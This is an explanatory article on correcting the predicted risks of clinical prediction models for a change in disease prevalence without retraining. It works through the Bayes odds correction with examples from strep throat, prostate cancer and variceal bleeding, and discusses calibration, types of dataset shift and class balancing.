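# Adjusting clinical risk models to a changed disease prevalence without retraining

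## Why does a risk model trained at one disease prevalence give wrong risks at another?

A clinical risk model takes a patient's findings, such as age, symptoms, blood results or a scan, and returns a predicted risk, which is the probability that the patient has a disease now or will have some outcome later. Developers fit the model to past patients whose outcomes they know. The prevalence among those patients, meaning the share who had the disease or went on to have the outcome, affects every risk the model returns. The risks therefore tend to be too high in a hospital where the disease is rarer and too low where it is more common. A one-line formula based on Bayes' theorem can correct them without retraining, but only under conditions that do not always hold.

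### Sore-throat rules in a new clinic

*The importance of disease prevalence in transporting clinical prediction rules* (Poses, Cebul and colleagues, 1986) tested three rules for distinguishing streptococcal sore throat ("strep"), a bacterial infection, from the far more common viral sore throats. In the source settings, where the rules were developed, 15 to 17% of patients had strep. In the target setting, where Poses and colleagues tested the rules on 310 patients, about 5% did. One rule overestimated the risk for 47% of these patients, another for 82% and the third for 93%. Yet all three ranked infected patients above uninfected ones as well as they had in the source settings. When Poses and colleagues put the local prevalence into a form of Bayes' theorem that uses likelihood ratios (explained below), the risks became accurate again.

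The best-known rule of this kind is the Centor score, which gives one point each for pus on the tonsils, tender glands at the front of the neck, a history of fever and the absence of a cough. In the emergency department where its developers derived it, 17.1% of adults with a sore throat had strep. The risk of strep was 2.5% for patients with no points, 6.5% with one, 15.4% with two, 31.6% with three and 55.7% with all four. A doctor who uses the 31.6% figure for a patient with three points is relying on that 17.1% prevalence.

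Later studies of the Centor score show the same error on a larger scale. Aalbers, O'Brien and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting streptococcal pharyngitis in adults in primary care*, pooled 15 of them, with 2,900 patients and prevalences from 4.7% to 37.6%. Taken together, the predicted and observed numbers of infections did not differ significantly. But the picture changed when they split the studies at the original 17.1%. Among patients with two or three points, the score predicted 43% too many infections in the low-prevalence studies and 23% too few in the high-prevalence ones. The good overall fit was probably, in part, two opposite errors cancelling out. (For patients with all four points, prevalence made little difference.)

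Aalbers and colleagues also tried the 1986 correction, adjusting each study for its own prevalence. The studies agreed better with one another afterwards, but the ratio of predicted to observed infections did not improve significantly. The original result therefore shows the problem clearly, but it is less certain how completely the correction solves it.

Prevalence here means the share of patients who have strep among those to whom a doctor applies the model, in this case people who come in with a sore throat. Incidence is the rate of new cases in a population, for example new strep infections per 1,000 residents per week. A strep outbreak raises the incidence and will usually raise the prevalence in the waiting room too. But if a wave of colds arrives in the same week, viral sore throats could fill the waiting room and lower the prevalence while the incidence of strep rises. The two are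 still related, so incidence can be a useful signal. In *Improved Diagnostic Accuracy of Group A Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, Fine, Nizet and Mandl pointed out that prediction rules ignore current local incidence, and used 82,062 visits to a US chain of retail clinics to measure how much adding it would improve a strep rule.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The source of the error is easier to see in odds than in probabilities. The odds of a disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it, so a prevalence of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and a prevalence of 15% is odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.176. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about −2.94 at 5%, −1.73 at 15% and zero at 50%. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for risk models, adds up a contribution from each finding on the log-odds scale, then converts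 the total to a probability.

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a set of findings is in people with the disease than in people without it. For a Centor score of three or more, Aalbers and colleagues put it at 2.68, which means that such scores are nearly three times as common among infected patients as among uninfected ones. Bayes' theorem joins the two quantities:

*odds of disease given the findings = odds of disease before the findings × likelihood ratio*

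The first term on the right is the prevalence, written as odds. The second is the evidence from the individual patient. A risk model usually returns only the combined result, with the source setting's prevalence already multiplied in. In a clinic with a different prevalence, the risk will be wrong even if the evidence carries the same weight, because the calculation still starts from the source setting's odds. The correction replaces those odds with the new clinic's.

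### What moves with prevalence and what need not

Doctors often use a model with a decision threshold, and treat, test or flag patients above it. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients above the threshold, and specificity is the share of non-diseased patients below it. For a Centor score of three or more, Aalbers and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 82%. Suppose the score has this sensitivity and specificity at two clinics that each see 2,000 patients with a sore throat, and the prevalence is 15% at one clinic and 5% at the other.

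| | Strep, 15% clinic | No strep, 15% clinic | Strep, 5% clinic | No strep, 5% clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 3 or 4 | 147 | 306 | 49 | 342 |
| Score 0 to 2 | 153 | 1,394 | 51 | 1,558 |
| All patients | 300 | 1,700 | 100 | 1,900 |

Sensitivity is calculated only from infected patients (147 of 300, or 49 of 100) and specificity only from uninfected patients. Changing only the ratio of infected to uninfected patients therefore changes neither measure, as van Amsterdam (2025) notes in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*.

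The positive predictive value is the share of patients above the threshold who have the disease, so it depends on how many patients there are with and without the disease. It is 32% (147 of 453) in the first clinic and 12.5% (49 of 391) in the second. The negative predictive value, the share of patients below the threshold who do not have the disease, rises from 90% to 97%. Predictive values also change with prevalence for a more accurate test. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, whose positive predictive value is 82% at a prevalence of 50% and 19% at a prevalence of 5%.

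British guidance at the time of the Aalbers review told doctors to consider immediate antibiotics at three points or more. About one in three patients who qualify has strep in the 15% clinic, compared with one in eight in the 5% clinic. The 5% clinic has fewer infected patients below the threshold (51 rather than 153) but more uninfected patients who qualify for antibiotics (342 rather than 306). *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* makes the same point about tuberculosis: for any given sensitivity and specificity, prevalence determines how many cases a test misses and how many healthy people get unnecessary treatment.

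A predicted risk is like a positive predictive value, but for patients with one particular set of findings rather than everyone above a threshold. It changes with prevalence for the same reason a positive predictive value does.

### Good ranking, wrong risks

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher risks to patients with the disease than to patients without it. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When prevalence changes, if sensitivity and specificity stay the same at every threshold, the AUC does too.

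The AUC is a poor check for wrong risks because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its risks by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but surgeons following the model would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

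A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% turn out to have the disease. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, its AUC was an excellent 0.91. But its calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average predicted risk with the observed prevalence, was poor, with 23% more cancers than the model predicted. The calibration intercept is another measure of this error. It is the constant that, when added to every patient's log-odds, makes the average predicted risk match the observed prevalence. For ADNEX it was 0.81, equivalent to multiplying every patient's odds by about 2.2.

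The calibration slope measures the spread of the predictions. Analysts estimate it by regressing outcomes on the predicted log-odds. A slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a confidence interval that included 1, so the spread was about right. A calibration curve plots observed frequency against predicted risk, and a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The ADNEX curve lay almost entirely above it. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the plot as one number, the average gap between predicted and observed risk across bins of patients. It is useful for comparisons, but it depends on how the analyst chooses the bins and does not show whether the risks are too high or too low.

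Van Calster and colleagues do not attribute the ADNEX error to prevalence, but a change in prevalence alone would also leave an intercept well away from zero and a slope close to 1. calzone's *Prevalence adjustment*, a tutorial for a software package that measures calibration, demonstrates this with 5,000 simulated cases, about half of them positive. It deletes half of the positives at random, which lowers the prevalence to 33%. This halves the odds, and the calibration intercept comes out at −0.69, the natural logarithm of one half. The ECE is 0.084, an average error of more than eight percentage points. Correcting for prevalence brings the intercept to −0.03 and the ECE to 0.014, and leaves the slope unchanged at 0.94.

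Researchers have often not checked for this kind of error. *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, a 2014 review, covered 78 articles that tested models on new patients, and 53 of them did not report any evaluation of calibration. Readers of such articles may see only how well a model separates patients with the disease from those without it, which a change in prevalence alone does not affect, and not how far its predicted risks are from the observed ones. Recalibration, the adjustment of a model's outputs to a new setting, was also rarely mentioned in medical imaging several years later. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) examined 53 works from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same public datasets as its own study, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

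### Kinds of change between settings

The two sore-throat clinics differed only in how many of their patients had strep. This is prior shift, also called label shift or prevalence shift. In the notation of *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), the frequency of each class *y* (here, diseased or not) changes, while *p(x | y)*, the distribution of findings *x* within each class, does not. Godau and colleagues list season, geography and the way patients enter a dataset as common causes. Van Amsterdam gives the example of a model that detects stroke on brain scans and is moved from an ordinary hospital to a specialist stroke centre. Far more of the centre's patients have had a stroke, but a stroke should look much the same on a scan in either place.

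Covariate shift is a change in the patients' characteristics while the risk of a patient with given characteristics stays the same. For example, a model that predicts cardiovascular events over ten years from age and diabetes might be moved from a general practice to a diabetes clinic. More of the clinic's patients have diabetes, so a larger share of them will have a heart attack or stroke. But if a 60-year-old with diabetes has the same risk in both places, the model stays calibrated, though its AUC may change. A prevalence correction would make the predictions worse by raising risks that were already correct. A hospital can't tell which kind of shift it faces from a difference in prevalence alone.

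Case mix is a broader and looser term. *Model-Based ROC Curve* uses it to mean the distribution of the predictors, so a change in case mix in this sense is close to covariate shift. In its wider sense, the term covers the whole make-up of the patient group, including disease severity, disease subtypes, other illnesses and who referred the patients. A change in any of these can alter how strongly the findings count as evidence for or against disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease in which a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in patients with systolic blood pressure up to 140 and 3.8 in patients with higher pressure. A positive result would therefore be much weaker evidence in a clinic that sees many people with high blood pressure, and no single change to the starting odds could correct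 the risks for everyone.

Sources differ on how often sensitivity and specificity change with prevalence. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat them as stable "for all intents and purposes" and leaves the exceptions as an advanced topic. That is reasonable for learning the arithmetic but less safe when moving a model between hospitals. *The spectrum effect* reports on 23 meta-analyses of test accuracy, about one in three of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5% for each percentage point of extra prevalence. Prevalence differs by ten points between the two imaginary sore-throat clinics, so specificity would differ by roughly one to five points, which is small compared with the fall in predictive value but not negligible.

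### Why a hospital might correct a model instead of retraining it

Retraining the model on local patients sometimes solves the problem, but a hospital where a disease is rare has few cases to learn from. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) reports that only 15 of the 310 patients in a paper by Cebul and Poses had a positive throat culture. With so few infections, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity of one rule ran from 52% to 95%. Fifteen infections are enough for a rough estimate of prevalence, between 3% and 8%, but far too few to re-estimate how much weight each symptom deserves.

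Lack of access can also prevent retraining. A hospital could pool its few cases with the original training data, but the developers may be unable to share patient records. If the model is a locked commercial product, staff may see only the risk it outputs. A prevalence correction needs only that risk and the old and new prevalences. Godau and colleagues propose a somewhat more elaborate method. They consider it a key advantage that their method works with any "black box" model and requires an estimate of the new prevalence instead of labelled local images, but they still consider a check on data from the new setting indispensable.

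Developers can also build the correction into the product. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes models, based on data from four academic sites, that predict antibiotic resistance before laboratory culture results are ready. Doctors at an outside hospital can enter their local resistance rate in a web application, which adjusts each prediction without retraining the models. The developers state that this adjustment assumes hospitals differ only in the proportion of infections that are resistant, so that patients with resistant infections look the same at every hospital, as do patients with susceptible infections.

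## How does the Bayes correction work?

The correction replaces the source prevalence reflected in a predicted risk with the target prevalence. This takes one line of arithmetic per patient, and most of the correction's strengths and limits follow from how the formula is derived.

### Replacing one prevalence with another

In a hypothetical example, a blood marker is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in people without a disease and 1.5 in people with it. The standard deviation is 1 in both groups. Developers build a risk model from this marker at a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease. A second hospital, where 5% of patients have it, wants to use the model. The marker has the same two distributions at both hospitals, so only the prevalence changes, which makes this a pure prior shift.

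A patient with a marker value of 1.40 gets a predicted risk of 40%. Bayes' theorem shows what went into that figure. Write *p* for the predicted risk, *s* for the source prevalence and LR for the likelihood ratio of the patient's findings:

*p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × LR*

The odds on the left are 0.667 (40 to 60), and the source prevalence odds are 0.25 (20 to 80). Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 2.67, so a marker value of 1.40 is 2.67 times as probable in a patient with the disease as in one without it. This ratio does not depend on the prevalence, so it also holds at the second hospital. Multiplying it by the target prevalence odds, 0.0526 (5 to 95), gives odds of 0.140, or a risk of 12.3%, compared with 40% at the first hospital.

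*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) treats the result of the division as the risk the patient would have if half of all patients were diseased. At a prevalence of 50%, the prevalence odds are 1, so the likelihood ratio equals the odds of disease. For this patient, it corresponds to a risk of 73%. Some models return risks of this kind from the start. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of a case-control study with equal numbers of people with and without a disease. Without correction, a model trained on such data will greatly overstate the risk of a rare disease in ordinary patients.

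### The same correction in three forms

The two steps, dividing and multiplying, collapse into one. With *t* for the target prevalence and *p′* for the corrected risk, the odds form is:

*p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × k, where k = [t / (1 − t)] ÷ [s / (1 − s)]*

In the example *k* is 0.0526 divided by 0.25, or about 0.21, and it is the same for every patient. Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease*, print an equivalent version that goes straight from one probability to the other:

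*p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)*

(The calzone tutorial has a misprint here. The last expression it gives for the corrected probability is actually the corrected odds, which for a patient at 95% in this example would come out as 4.)

It is tempting to skip the odds and multiply each risk by the ratio of the prevalences, which here means dividing by four. That works tolerably for low risks and badly for high ones:

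| Marker value | Likelihood ratio | Risk at 20% prevalence | Corrected risk at 5% prevalence | Risk divided by four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.29 | 0.21 | 5% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.21 | 0.44 | 10% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 20% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1.40 | 2.67 | 40% | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| 1.94 | 6 | 60% | 24.0% | 15.0% |
| 2.60 | 16 | 80% | 45.7% | 20.0% |
| 3.64 | 76 | 95% | 80.0% | 23.8% |

At either hospital, a patient whose marker value is equally likely with and without the disease has a risk equal to that hospital's prevalence. Strong evidence limits how far the correction moves the risk, which is why the patient at 95% falls only to 80%. The correction leaves a risk of exactly 0% or 100% unchanged, so it cannot help when a model wrongly predicts either value.

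On the log-odds scale, multiplication becomes addition. Writing logit for the log-odds of a probability:

*logit p′ = logit p − logit s + logit t*

For the patient at 40%, the corrected log-odds are −0.41 + 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.96, which again corresponds to a probability of 12.3%. The last two terms add up to −1.56 before rounding. This is the offset, a constant that the correction adds to every patient's log-odds.

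The third form covers models that choose among several diagnoses. Saerens and colleagues multiply the probability of each diagnosis *i* by the ratio of its new share of patients to its old one, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

*p′ᵢ = pᵢ (tᵢ / sᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ (tⱼ / sⱼ)*

Suppose a chest X-ray model was trained on patients of whom 50% had clear lungs, 30% bacterial pneumonia and 20% viral pneumonia, and that in a flu season the shares become 50%, 10% and 40%. For one patient, the model gives these diagnoses probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Multiplying each probability by the ratio of the new share to the old (1, one third and 2) gives 0.20, 0.17 and 0.60. Dividing each result by their total, 0.97, gives 21%, 17% and 62%. The most likely diagnosis is now viral rather than bacterial pneumonia. Dividing by the total also slightly raises the probability of clear lungs, even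 though the share of patients with clear lungs has not changed. With only two classes, diseased and not diseased, this formula gives the same answer as the odds form.

Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, derives a more general formula that holds for almost any difference between two settings. It gives each diagnosis a further factor, which measures how much more or less common the patient's findings have become among people with that diagnosis. Under prior shift these factors all equal 1, but they cancel whenever they are equal to one another. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, calls this slightly weaker condition an "invariant density ratio". The correction therefore strictly needs only the likelihood ratio to stay the same, so a set of findings may become rarer or more common at the new hospital if its frequency changes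 by the same factor in people with and without the disease.

### Same ranking, new intercept

Because *k* is positive, the correction does not change how patients rank by risk, so the AUC stays the same. In the running example, a formula from Chen and colleagues gives an AUC of 0.86 at any prevalence, with or without the correction. However, because the corrected risks are lower, an unchanged decision threshold will select fewer patients.

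An unchanged AUC is not evidence that the correction has worked, because adding the same offset to every patient's log-odds leaves their ranking unchanged. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports using the correction after SMOTE, a technique that balances training data by creating artificial cases that lie between real ones. The AUC was 0.863 before and after, but the ECE did not improve. An offset can correct for the change in the size of the diseased class, but not for the change SMOTE also makes to the distribution of findings within that class.

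In a logistic regression model, the correction adds the offset to the intercept and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. In the running example, the log-odds of disease are −2.51 plus 1.5 times the marker value at the first hospital, and −4.07 plus 1.5 times the marker value at the second. Chen and colleagues prove that only the intercept changes for any number of markers, provided the markers follow normal distributions with the same spread and correlations in both groups. The correction doesn't need normal distributions or a logistic model, because it can add the offset to log-odds from any source.

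The offset also does not change the calibration slope, because adding a constant to every patient's log-odds changes only the intercept of the regression used to estimate the slope. If a model's high risks are too high and its low risks too low, the correction will move them all in the same direction without correcting their spread.

### The correction in a prostate cancer model

Radtke, Giganti and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men*, print the log-odds form inside a working clinical model. The model estimates the chance that a first biopsy will find significant prostate cancer. Its developers trained it in Heidelberg, where 45.6% of the men had such a cancer. At a London hospital, where 29% did, it ranked the men just as well as in a new group from Heidelberg (an AUC of 0.86 in both) but overestimated their risks. The adjusted formula is:

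*logit(risk) = −3.623 − logit(0.456) + logit(0.245) + 0.550 log(PSA) − 0.020 volume + 0.034 age + 0.712 (suspicious rectal examination) + 0.299 (PI-RADS 2) + 1.198 (PI-RADS 3) + 1.841 (PI-RADS 4) + 3.094 (PI-RADS 5)*

PSA is the blood level of prostate-specific antigen, volume is the size of the prostate in millilitres, and PI-RADS is a five-point score for how suspicious the MRI scan looks. Each term in brackets counts as 1 if it applies to the patient and 0 if not. The second and third terms are the correction. They add up to −0.95, which multiplies every man's odds by about 0.39.

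For a man of 65 with a PSA of 7.2, a prostate of 42 ml, a normal rectal examination and a PI-RADS score of 4, the risk calculated with natural logarithms is 66% before the correction and 43% after it. The target prevalence of 24.5% comes from the Rotterdam data behind an older risk calculator. Radtke and colleagues chose it to compare the two models on equal terms. With London's own prevalence of 29%, the same man's risk would be 49%. They warn that the adjustment depends on assumptions about the patients "that might be critical".

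### Why the corrected risks should average to the target prevalence

When the assumptions hold, the corrected risks of all the patients in the target setting have an average of exactly *t*. To see why, take the patients who share one set of findings, *x*. Their corrected risk, *p′(x)*, is the share of them who have the disease. Multiply it by *q(x)*, the share of all target patients who have those findings, and the product is the share of all target patients who have both the findings and the disease. Another way to get that last share is to start from the diseased patients, who make up *t* of the total, and multiply by *f(x)*, the share of them who have the findings. So:

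*q(x) × p′(x) = t × f(x)*

Now add up both sides over every possible set of findings. The left side becomes the average corrected risk. On the right, the values of *f(x)* add up to 1, because every diseased patient has some set of findings, and only *t* remains. (For a continuous marker, an integral replaces the sum.)

In the running example, the uncorrected risks at the second hospital average 15.2%, about three times the true prevalence. This average is below 20% because fewer patients there have high marker values. The corrected risks average 5%.

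This lets a hospital check the correction without outcome data. Staff can run the model on a batch of local patients, correct the risks and compare the average corrected risk with the prevalence they entered. A clear mismatch may mean that the prevalence is wrong, that the model was badly calibrated to begin with, or that the findings within the diseased or non-diseased group differ between the two settings.

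The check is rather insensitive, because the average corrected risk shifts towards whatever prevalence staff enter. If they entered 10% at the second hospital, where the true prevalence is 5%, the corrected risks would average 8.8%. Chance alone would often produce a gap of that size in a batch of 100 patients. A good match also does not prove that individual risks are right, since errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they seem to have done in the pooled Centor studies. The check cannot reveal a wrong prevalence if the hospital estimated it with the iterative method of Saerens and colleagues, which adjusts the prevalence until it equals the average corrected risk.

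### Calibrate first, then shift

The derivation recovers the likelihood ratio from the model's output, so any error in that output in the source setting passes through the likelihood ratio into the corrected risk. Flores and colleagues show that an error keeps its size on the log-odds scale but may grow or shrink as a probability. Suppose the model in the running example returned 97% for a patient whose true risk at the first hospital was 95%. At the second hospital, the corrected risk would be 87% and the true risk 80%, so the two-point error would grow to seven points. If the model returned 7% for a patient whose true risk was 5%, the two-point error would shrink to about half a point. If the prevalence rose rather than fell, errors would grow among low-risk patients instead.

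A model that is calibrated in the source setting still needs the offset. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives a simulated example in which the model returns the true source risks, yet its predictions become miscalibrated when the share of one class rises from 50% to 80%. A model therefore needs both calibration and the offset, and the order in which they are applied matters.

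Neural networks are the usual concern because they often return overconfident probabilities, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes. Suppose a network returns twice the correct log-odds. A patient whose true risk is 40% at the first hospital, and therefore 12.3% at the second, gets a prediction of 31%. Halving the log-odds restores the 40%, and adding the offset then gives the correct 12.3%. Adding the offset without calibrating gives 8.6%. Adding the offset before halving gives 23.4%, because this halves the offset too.

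The halving in this example is temperature scaling, a popular way to calibrate neural networks that divides all the log-odds by a single number, the temperature. It cannot replace the offset, because log-odds of zero stay at zero. A risk of 50% therefore remains 50% at any temperature, and no other risk can cross 50%. In the running example, a temperature of about 0.21 would lower the first patient's risk from 40% to the correct 12.3%, but it would also raise the risk of the patient at 80% to 99.9%, when the correct figure is 45.7%.

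Godau and colleagues therefore fit a constant for each class alongside the temperature. They fit both on labelled source data, weighting each class by the ratio of its target share to its source share, so that a single fit calibrates the model and adjusts it to the target prevalence. Without the weights, calibration on source data can improve the risk estimates but does not adapt them to a new prevalence. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) makes this point about several common methods. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), temperatures fitted on one collection of chest X-rays did not consistently improve ECE on another, though the two collections probably differed in more than prevalence.

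Temperature scaling can leave predictions biased even when prevalence has not changed. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On new images from the same source, the average predictions still differed systematically from the true class shares. Adding a constant for each class largely removed this bias. With two classes, their method amounts to Platt scaling, a logistic regression of outcomes on the model's log-odds, which adjusts both slope and intercept. They recommend first calibrating this way on source patients held out of training, and then correcting for prevalence. For the source prevalence, they use the average calibrated prediction, which may differ from the share of cases in the training data if some bias remains.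 *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) similarly cautions that the class shares a model has effectively learned may differ from those in its training data.

Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, prove that calibrating the model at source and then correcting for prevalence is the best possible recalibration under prior shift. Let *h* be the function that turns each model output into the true source risk of patients with that output, and let *g* be the prevalence correction. The best recalibration for the target setting is then *g(h(output))*, which leaves no calibration error and loses none of the information in the model's output. Developers must estimate both functions from limited data, and Sun and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting error. One part of this limit comes from errors in the estimated prevalences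 and another from imperfect calibration at source. The second part is multiplied by a factor that grows with the size of the shift.

They also tested the steps separately in a simulation, with 1,000 labelled cases from a source setting at 50% prevalence and 100 from a target setting at 10%. The model's log-odds were a quarter as large as they should have been. The typical (root-mean-square) error in a patient's risk was about 16 percentage points with the shift alone, about 14 with source calibration alone, and about 6 with both. Recalibrating directly on the 100 target cases did worst, at about 23 points, because with so few cases their method could sort patients into only four or five risk groups.

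## Where do the two prevalences in the formula come from?

The correction needs a source prevalence, *s*, and a target prevalence, *t*, and either can be hard to find. Developers often deliberately change the share of cases in their training data, and a hospital may not know how common the disease is among the patients it plans to score.

A wrong value for either prevalence changes the offset, which shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount. In the running example, if staff at the second hospital entered 10% instead of 5%, the patient whose risk should fall from 40% to 12.3% would get 22.9%. Every patient's odds would be 2.1 times what they should be. A patient who should get 2.3% would get 4.7%, and one who should get 80% would get 89%. At low prevalences, the size of the shift depends on the relative error in the prevalence, so entering 2% instead of 1% shifts the log-odds about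 as much as entering 10% instead of 5%.

### The prevalence the model learned

The right value for *s* is the prevalence reflected in the model's risks, which may differ from the prevalence at the hospital that supplied the data. The two differ in a case-control study with equal numbers of people with and without the disease, and also when developers start with ordinary patients and balance the data afterwards. Undersampling discards some of the patients without the disease, oversampling duplicates some of those with it, and class weights make errors on diseased patients count for more during training. If developers multiply the diseased group by *a* and the non-diseased group by *b*, the model should learn a prevalence of:

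*s / (1 − s) = original prevalence odds × a / b*

Suppose the developers at the first hospital had kept all the diseased patients and a random quarter of the others. The training prevalence would be 50%, and the patient whose predicted risk was 40% would now get 73%. Correcting from 50% to 5% gives 12.3%, as before. But a user who entered the hospital's own prevalence of 20% as *s* would get 36%.

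This kind of balancing is common but seems to bring little benefit. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) summarises the main evidence. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports that undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all made logistic regression strongly overestimate the risk of the rarer class. None of them raised the AUC, and moving the decision threshold improved the balance of sensitivity and specificity just as much. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Tipping the Balance* on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Balancing the classes lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080.

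Balancing the training data pulls predicted risks towards 50%, so it can also make the predicted risk of a common outcome too low. This may have happened in *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, which tested models of late hospital arrival after a stroke. At a second hospital, the log-odds from a logistic model trained with SMOTE were 1.10 too low on average, compared with 0.28 for one trained without SMOTE.

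Random undersampling leaves the findings within each class unchanged, so an offset can undo it. The nominal class ratio is a less reliable guide for other methods. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, undersampling and oversampling both produced training data with equal numbers of cases and non-cases. The average ECE of the tree-based models rose from 0.052 to 0.186 with undersampling, but only to 0.064 with oversampling and 0.058 with class weights. These flexible models probably fit the duplicated cases closely without raising the predicted risks of other patients much. If so, an offset that assumed a training prevalence of 50% would overcorrect.

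The paper attributes the worst result, an ECE of 0.395 on a dataset with 34 cases, mainly to the small training sets that undersampling left (about 50 examples). It cites another balanced sample of the same size that did equally badly. But that sample also had a prevalence of 50%, so the comparison cannot show whether the small training set or the wrong prevalence caused the high ECE.

If the developers still have source patients in their ordinary proportions, they can avoid the problem by calibrating the model on those patients first. The right *s* is then the prevalence in that group, however the model was trained. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Platt scaling lowered the ECE after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. But the SMOTE review reports simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which recalibration could not always repair the damage.

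### A score built from equal numbers of cases and controls

VA-BLED, a score published in November 2026, shows how developers can handle this openly. It estimates the risk that patients with cirrhosis will bleed within a year from oesophageal varices, which are swollen veins in the gullet. Denk, Schröder and colleagues built it from 54 patients who bled and 54 who did not (*Development and internal validation of VA-BLED for 1-year esophageal variceal bleeding risk*). Half of this sample bled, but the yearly risk of a first bleed ranges from about 5% with small varices to 15% or more with large ones. The team therefore kept the coefficients and provided separate intercepts for prevalences of 5%, 10% and 15%.

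With a source prevalence of 50%, the offset is the log-odds of the target prevalence. A patient with a risk of 80% in the balanced data would have a risk of 17%, 31% or 41% in the three scenarios. Denk and colleagues warn that these figures depend on the assumed event rate and are not validated absolute risks.

They found the intercepts by setting the average predicted risk to the target prevalence. This works only if the average represents a group in which that share of patients bleed. In the balanced sample, where half the patients bled, correctly shifted risks should average more than the target. (The published risk zones for the simpler of the two models, at an assumed prevalence of 10%, imply an average of about 14%.)

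Other figures also need converting. For the same model and scenario, the paper lists 11.4 high-risk patients per 100, but that is the share in the balanced sample. At the reported sensitivity of about 19% and specificity of about 96%, the model would classify only about 5.3 per 100 patients as high risk in a clinic where 10% of patients bleed.

### Models with no training prevalence

A zero-shot model performs a task from a description, without training on labelled examples of it, so it has no training prevalence. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (October 2026) tests a substitute called the implicit prior, which is the model's average prediction over unlabelled examples from a reference setting. If the model were calibrated in that setting, this average would equal the prevalence there.

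The experiments used text classification, not clinical data, and simulated prior shift by resampling. For a commercial model called Jev, combining the implicit prior with an iterative estimate of the new class shares (the EM algorithm, explained below) lowered the ECE under shift by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated. The ECE did not change significantly on the other three datasets.

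Using the true class shares as the source prior made calibration worse than no correction. On financial news, Jev gave the "neutral" class an average probability of 41%, although 59.5% of the examples were neutral. Under shift, the expected calibration error was 0.107 without correction, 0.089 with the implicit prior and 0.172 with the true shares. Dividing by the true shares treats Jev's bias against the neutral class as if it were a change in class frequencies.

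Using the implicit prior corrects only for changes since the reference setting and leaves the original errors in place. On hate speech, it lowered the ECE from 0.271 to 0.254, while calibrating on labelled examples and then applying EM lowered it to 0.071.

### Counting cases among the patients to be scored

The simplest way to estimate the target prevalence is to count cases. A hospital can use its own records, results from a surveillance system, or a random sample of recent patients whose diagnoses staff have checked. The count has to cover the kind of patients the model will score and use the model developers' definition of the disease.

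Plausible prevalence figures can differ widely, as they do in two of the datasets used by Andersen and colleagues. In one US survey, 13.9% of adults reported having diabetes. In another, which excluded people already diagnosed, 4.0% had undiagnosed diabetes. A model that screens for undiagnosed diabetes needs the second figure. Entering the first would make everyone's predicted odds almost four times too high, so a true risk of 5% would appear as 17%.

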